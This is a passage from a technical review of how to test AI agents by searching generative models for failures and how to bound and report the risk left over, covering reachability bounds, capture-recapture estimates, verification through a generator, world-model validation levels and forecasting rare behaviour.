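The last step separates failures that the generator could have produced from those it apparently could not. Suppose the direct search finds 80 distinct valid failures and the latent search finds 30 of them. Inversion reproduces 35 of the other 50, so the latent search could have found those 35 with more time or a better algorithm. The generator probably cannot produce the remaining 15, or 19% of the 80, though inversion can also fail on cases that the generator could produce. The overlap of 30 can also help estimate how many failures neither search found.

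It may be difficult to hide from the judges which search produced each case. In the kitchen study, direct search produced empty rooms and less symmetry, so a judge might learn to recognize its layouts and reject them for looking odd. Written criteria, such as whether the cooks can reach every ingredient, help prevent this. The judges should rate realism separately.

The tester should also list the valid failures that only the latent search found. If there are many, the direct search is wasting trials on invalid or uninteresting situations, and a tester who dropped the generator would miss failures too.

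No published study appears to have made this whole comparison. The kitchen study ran both searches in the same simulator, but its direct search did not look for failures. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that had no traffic model, but only in scenes where both caused a collision. Riccio and Tonella had people judge images from both pixel-based and latent searches, but collected the same number of failures from each tool instead of giving each the same budget. They also did not test whether the latent searches could reproduce the valid failures that the pixel-based tools found.

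## Estimating and reporting the risk that remains

A failure search produces a list of failures, but someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs to know how often it will fail in use. Let F mean that the agent fails in a situation drawn from deployment, and let R mean that the situation lies in the reachable set. Every failure happens either inside that set or outside it, so

P(F) = P(F and R) + P(F and not R).

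The last term, the off-manifold risk, cannot exceed P(not R), the probability that a situation in deployment falls outside the reachable set, because only some of those situations lead to failure. Suppose 1% of the kitchens a robot will meet are unreachable, and the robot fails in 20% of those and in 0.01% of the rest. The off-manifold risk is then 0.2%, well under the limit of 1%, but about 95% of all failures happen in the unreachable kitchens.

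Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's accuracy in a similar way. They call a state blind if the data contain fewer than τ examples of it, and write accuracy as (1 − B)·A₁ + B·A₂, where B is the total probability of blind states, A₁ is accuracy in well-supported states and A₂ is accuracy in blind ones. B depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the states. In recordings from body-worn sensors, 14 activities became 78 states when the researchers also accounted for the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. Similarly, a looser tolerance ε enlarges the reachable set, so a tester should fix ε before looking at the results.

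### Why search results are not failure rates

A search returns to the kinds of situation that have already produced failures, so the share of its trials that fail depends largely on how effective the search is. In Delecki and colleagues' spacecraft test, the trained diffusion model produced failures more than a million times as often as random simulation did, although both tested the same landing program.

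Drawing codes at random from the prior avoids this problem, but it gives the failure rate for the generator's output, which may differ from the rate in deployment. Narrow corridors, for example, may be more or less common in homes than in Overcooked levels. If the tester knows the probability of each situation x in deployment, p(x), and in the generator's output, q(x), weighting each result by p(x)/q(x) corrects for the difference. But testers rarely know p(x), and a GAN does not provide q(x). Weighting also cannot account for situations that the generator never produces.

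A search that finds nothing does not show that P(F and R) is zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimized searches can miss behaviours by searching the wrong space or settling on a poor solution. Such searches can also err the other way, by finding behaviours too rare ever to come up in use.

### Bounding the share of unreachable situations

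To estimate P(not R), a tester can collect fresh cases from deployment and try to reproduce each one by inversion. The cases must be independent of one another, and the tester must not have used them to train or tune the generator.

Suppose the tester collects 3,000 cases and reproduces all of them. If the true share of unreachable situations were u, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − u)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when u is 0.0998%, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%. For a sample of n cases with none unreachable, the bound is approximately 3/n.

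If 12 of the 3,000 cases are unreachable, the best estimate of u is 0.4%. The upper bound is about 0.65%, the value of u at which we would find 12 or fewer unreachable cases only 5% of the time.

A search that finds no failures cannot by itself show that the total failure probability is below this bound. Even if the agent never failed inside the reachable set, the 3,000 clean cases would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000 situations. A robot that meets 10,000 situations a day would then fail ten times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean cases, no matter how long the search ran.

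Running the agent in the unreachable cases can tighten the bound. If it succeeds in all 12, none of the 3,000 cases was both unreachable and a failure, and the 95% bound on off-manifold risk falls from 0.65% to 0.1%. By the same reasoning, a tester who could run the agent in all 3,000 cases and saw no failures could bound the total failure probability at 0.1% without a generator. But the cases are often recordings of a different driver or robot, so the tester would have to rebuild each one by hand to run the agent in it. That may be practical for 12 cases but not for 3,000.

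If the program running the inversion test fails to find a code for a reachable case, the bound comes out too high, which is the safer error. The bound comes out too low if the tester accepts a reproduction that lacks the detail that makes the agent fail. For example, if the test recognizes only 80% of unreachable cases, 3,000 clean results support a bound of 0.125% rather than 0.1%.

### When the bound fails

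The bound applies only to the conditions from which the tester sampled. Suppose the tester collected all 3,000 cases in summer, but 10% of winter situations involve snow. The summer cases provide no information about snow, so the tester has to allow for every snowy situation being unreachable. The bound for winter rises from 0.1% to about 10.1%.

Correlation between cases weakens the bound too. Suppose the 3,000 cases are images from 30 drives, with 100 from each. If the images from each drive are either all reachable or all unreachable, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5%. For weaker correlation, a common approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per drive and ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same drive. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, which gives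 a bound of about 1.1%.

The bound has no basis when there is an adversary. Sampling ordinary Go games, for example, can't establish an upper limit on how often an opponent will try the ring attack.

### Deciding when to stop testing

The bound also assumes that the tester chose the number of cases in advance. A tester who recalculates the bound after every case and stops at a favourable moment will report one that is too low more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. This bound limits the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. It excludes known kinds because developers can fix them or plan for them.

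The method works like a betting game. To test whether the probability could still be 1%, imagine a gambler who bets that no new kind of failure will appear. Each session without one multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01, and each new kind of failure multiplies it by 0.01. If the probability is at least 1%, the gambler's money does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. It reaches that level after 302 clean sessions in a row, and the tester can then rule out a probability of 1%. Fixing the number of sessions in advance would have required 299, so being able to keep checking adds only three sessions in this case. A single new kind of failure would take 99% of this gambler's money, so Li and colleagues average over many sizes of bet and many starting times.

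On records of people using coding agents, the method gave lower upper bounds than an older estimator, even when that estimator was not adjusted for repeated checks. The method also extends to test tasks that differ from deployment in a known way, and to automatic labels that are sometimes wrong. Because the method samples tasks from deployment, its bound includes failures that a generator could not have produced.

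Software testers already use the older estimator. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find errors. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to sampling insects in a rainforest, where the number of species seen only once helps an ecologist estimate how many remain unseen. If f₁ kinds of behaviour have each appeared exactly once in n random inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input shows a new kind is f₁/n. With 10,000 inputs and 20 behaviours seen once, this is 0.2%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the estimate also serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, since an error would be a new kind of behaviour.

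Böhme tested such estimates by running a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer favours inputs like those that worked before. But the estimates cover only what the fuzzer can generate. For a search through a generative model, the same calculation would estimate the chance that continuing the search would find something new. That chance can be close to zero even when deployment contains many failures that the search cannot reach.

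*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, 2025) uses the largest differences in program behaviour found so far to estimate the risk that further fuzzing would find a larger one. In tests on Java libraries, this let the fuzzer stop early and saved tens of millions of executed instructions on average. This estimate, too, applies only to what the same fuzzer would find next.

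### Estimating the failures that two searches missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Testers can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two failure searches. Suppose one search finds 40 types of failure, another finds 30, and 12 types appear on both lists. The first search found 12 of the second search's 30 types, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the types that exist, there are 100 in total. In general, the estimated total is N = n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of types found by each search and m is the number found by both. Together the searches found 58 types, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. The overlap of 12 is small, so chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 16.

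The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all types are equally easy to find. The estimate is too low when there are types that neither search can produce, which is always the case when both searches use the same generator. Suppose there are 200 types, but both searches can produce only the same 100. One search could find 40 types and the other 30, with 12 in common, and the estimate would be 100.

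Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose there are 100 types, 20 easy and 80 hard, and each search finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each search then finds about 26 types, 17 of them shared, and the formula gives a total of 40.

If the searches tend to find different failures, the estimate is too high. Suppose half of 100 types involve narrow corridors and half involve clutter. The first search finds 60% of the corridor types and 20% of the clutter types, and the second finds 10% and 50%. The first finds 40 types in total and the second finds 30, with eight in common, so the estimate is 150 instead of 100.

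Combining a direct search with a search through the generator can give a better estimate. In the comparison described earlier, the direct search found 80 failure types, 30 of which the latent search also found. If the latent search found 45 in all, the estimated total is 80 × 45/30 = 120, of which the two searches together found 95. Types that the generator can't produce don't bias this estimate if the direct search is as good at finding them as it is at finding the others. If it is better at finding them, the estimate will be too high, and if it is worse, too low. Neither search can find failures that depend on something missing from the simulator.

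Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program in 1972. If a tester finds 40 of 50 planted defects and 20 real ones, the estimate is 25 real defects in total. Critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low. In 1973 Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester, as in the example with 40 and 30 types. According to the review *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers began applying the method in 1992 to software inspections, in which several people check the same document for defects.

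Briand and colleagues compared several versions of the formula using requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, each checked by six to eight professionals. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the versions was accurate enough. The researchers recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Comparing one latent search with one direct search is equivalent to using only two inspectors. Repeating either search with new random starts would not add an inspector with different blind spots, so a reliable estimate requires several searches that work in different ways.

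*Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) drops the assumption that inspectors find errors independently and uses the correlations between inspectors instead. This can correct for inspectors' similar habits, but failures that no search can find never appear in the data.

### Proofs that hold for a generator's output

A tester can sometimes prove that the agent never fails in the reachable set, instead of searching it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a program that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. Each image has 128 pixels, too many for existing verification methods. The researchers trained a GAN to produce the image given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and a two-number latent code. They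 then connected the GAN to the steering program, which gave a single network with these four inputs that was small enough to check.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program calculated the range of steering angles that any image from the generator could cause, and used that range to find the cells the aircraft could enter next. The calculation showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a reasonably small heading error will stay on it. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it also reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds. The result was inconclusive for some cells near the edges, because the method overestimates where the aircraft could go.

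Katz and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. They measured how much this leaves out by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest generated image, and found that one version of the generator had missed large parts of the dashed centre line. They also found flawed images at the edges of the latent space, so they limited each latent number to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1. This removed 36% of the latent space from the proof, although they report little effect on how well the generator matched the training images.

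All of those images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, so the distances give no information about other runways or bad weather. The proof also covers only generated images. A real image may differ slightly from a generated one, and a steering program can respond differently to a small change in the pixels. To use the proof in the risk split, a tester would have to extend it to all images within the tolerance ε of a generated one. Katz and colleagues list adding such pixel noise to the verification as future work.

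The bound on P(not R) must also apply to whole runs. If each of 100 images in a run independently has a 0.1% chance of lying outside the set, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, set out two conditions that a generator should meet before anyone relies on it in this way. Their generator takes an image x and a code z and returns a changed version of the image, such as the same room under different lighting. The set of allowed changes is S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}, where r limits the length of the code. The first condition, the necessary subset property, requires some image in S(x) to lie within a distance δ of a real changed image x̃. The second, sufficient likelihood, requires the generator to give x̃ at least a minimum probability. The first condition matters for missed failures and the second for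 random sampling. S(x) can meet both conditions and still contain invalid images.

Wong and Kolter prove that a variational autoencoder of this kind meets both conditions if its training objective reaches a high enough level. The guaranteed error δ shrinks as the reconstructions improve, but Wong and Kolter note that real networks may not reach the theoretical limit. On test images of rooms under new lighting, the average squared error was 0.006 with the best code they found and 0.049 with random codes. Even when the average error is this low, the generator can still reproduce some images badly.

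The chosen limit on z, r, matters as much as the generator. Their most robust image classifier was correct on 72.1% of images with r = 2.7 and on 55.6% with r = 10.2, under the worst blur, weather and similar effects the search could find. Those limits are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the codes that the encoder gave to real examples, so a quarter of those examples had codes beyond even the larger limit. A robustness figure therefore means little without r.

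### A standard for world-model simulators

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-level standard for deciding when test results from a world model count as evidence of safety. A model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays coherent over time |
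| L1 | Different actions by the agent lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
| L2 | The developers declare the conditions and length of time for which the model is valid, and the model detects and refuses anything outside them |
| L3 | When a failure occurs at or beyond those limits, testers can tell whether the model or the agent caused it |
| L4 | Within the limits, simulated results match real ones |

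Results at L0 and L1 do not count as evidence about safety. The Veo evaluation found a strong correlation between predicted and real success rates, but this would not be enough to reach L4, which also requires the simulator to have declared limits and a way to refuse cases outside them.

A model that refuses unfamiliar cases would also help split the risk, because the share of fresh deployment cases it refuses estimates P(not R). The accuracy of that estimate depends on the detector, and Oefinger and colleagues say that no general method yet exists for defining these limits and reliably detecting cases outside them across different kinds of robots.

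They measured the lower levels for two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips. Vista's video was more realistic by two standard measures, but Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre 54% of the time and Vista only 33%, where chance would give 12.5%. Epona's average error from the commanded path also stayed within half a lane width for 3.2 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for Vista. Choosing between them by video realism would have favoured the model that responded less accurately to the driver.

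Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's videos themselves but used published ones for Vista, which weakens the comparison. Two models are also too few to establish how often realism and accuracy diverge. The researchers did not test whether either model could refuse unfamiliar cases, so neither reached L2. They present the levels as a first proposal and have not shown that meeting all five is enough.

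### Forecasting rare behaviour

A bound of 0.1% is of little use for a chatbot that answers billions of questions. Jones and colleagues try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each question, they estimate the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. That probability can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. Small probabilities add up over many questions. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

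The method takes the ten questions with the highest probabilities and fits a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of how rare such a question is. Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions have a p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of p goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks to two-thirds of its size. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold step in rarity. The next step takes it to −2.67, so a question at the one-in-10,000 level should have a p of about one in 470, and a question at the one-in-100,000 level should have a p of about one in 60.

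Jones and colleagues tested this on language models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions was too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts rely on test questions and deployment questions coming from the same distribution. In the experiments on dangerous substances, another language model wrote both the questions used to make the forecasts and those used to check them. The results therefore show that the method can predict what happens with many more questions from the same generator, but they do not show that it can predict the effect of questions that generator would never write. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in how people use a model or attackers who adapt their questions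 to it. They suggest using past conversations or small trials to keep the test questions representative.

### What to report

A tester who reports the results of a search through a generative model should state:

- what the training data were, including the number of independent designs or recordings, where they came from, whether they contained failures and which cases the tester held back
- how the tester limited the search, including the range of latent codes, any penalties and repair rules, the tolerance ε and the number of simulations
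- how the tester checked the failures, including who judged validity, how many failures they judged, how many they confirmed and how often each failure recurred
- which known failures the generator could not reproduce, and how many fresh deployment cases were unreachable, with the date and method of sampling
- the resulting claim, with its confidence level, the version of the agent and the conditions to which it applies.

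For example, suppose a search runs 10,000 simulations of a kitchen robot and finds 14 distinct valid failures. The tester then samples 3,000 homes independently from the robot's planned sales area and finds that the generator cannot reproduce 12 of their kitchens. The tester can then report: "Our search found 14 distinct valid failures among kitchens this generator can produce, and we are 95% confident that at most 0.65% of kitchens in the sales area are ones it cannot reproduce."

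The claim "The robot fails in only 0.14% of realistic kitchens" overstates the result. The 0.14% is 14 divided by 10,000, which isn't a failure rate because it depends on which kitchens the search tested. Calling the kitchens "realistic" also obscures the fact that the search could never have tested 12 real ones.
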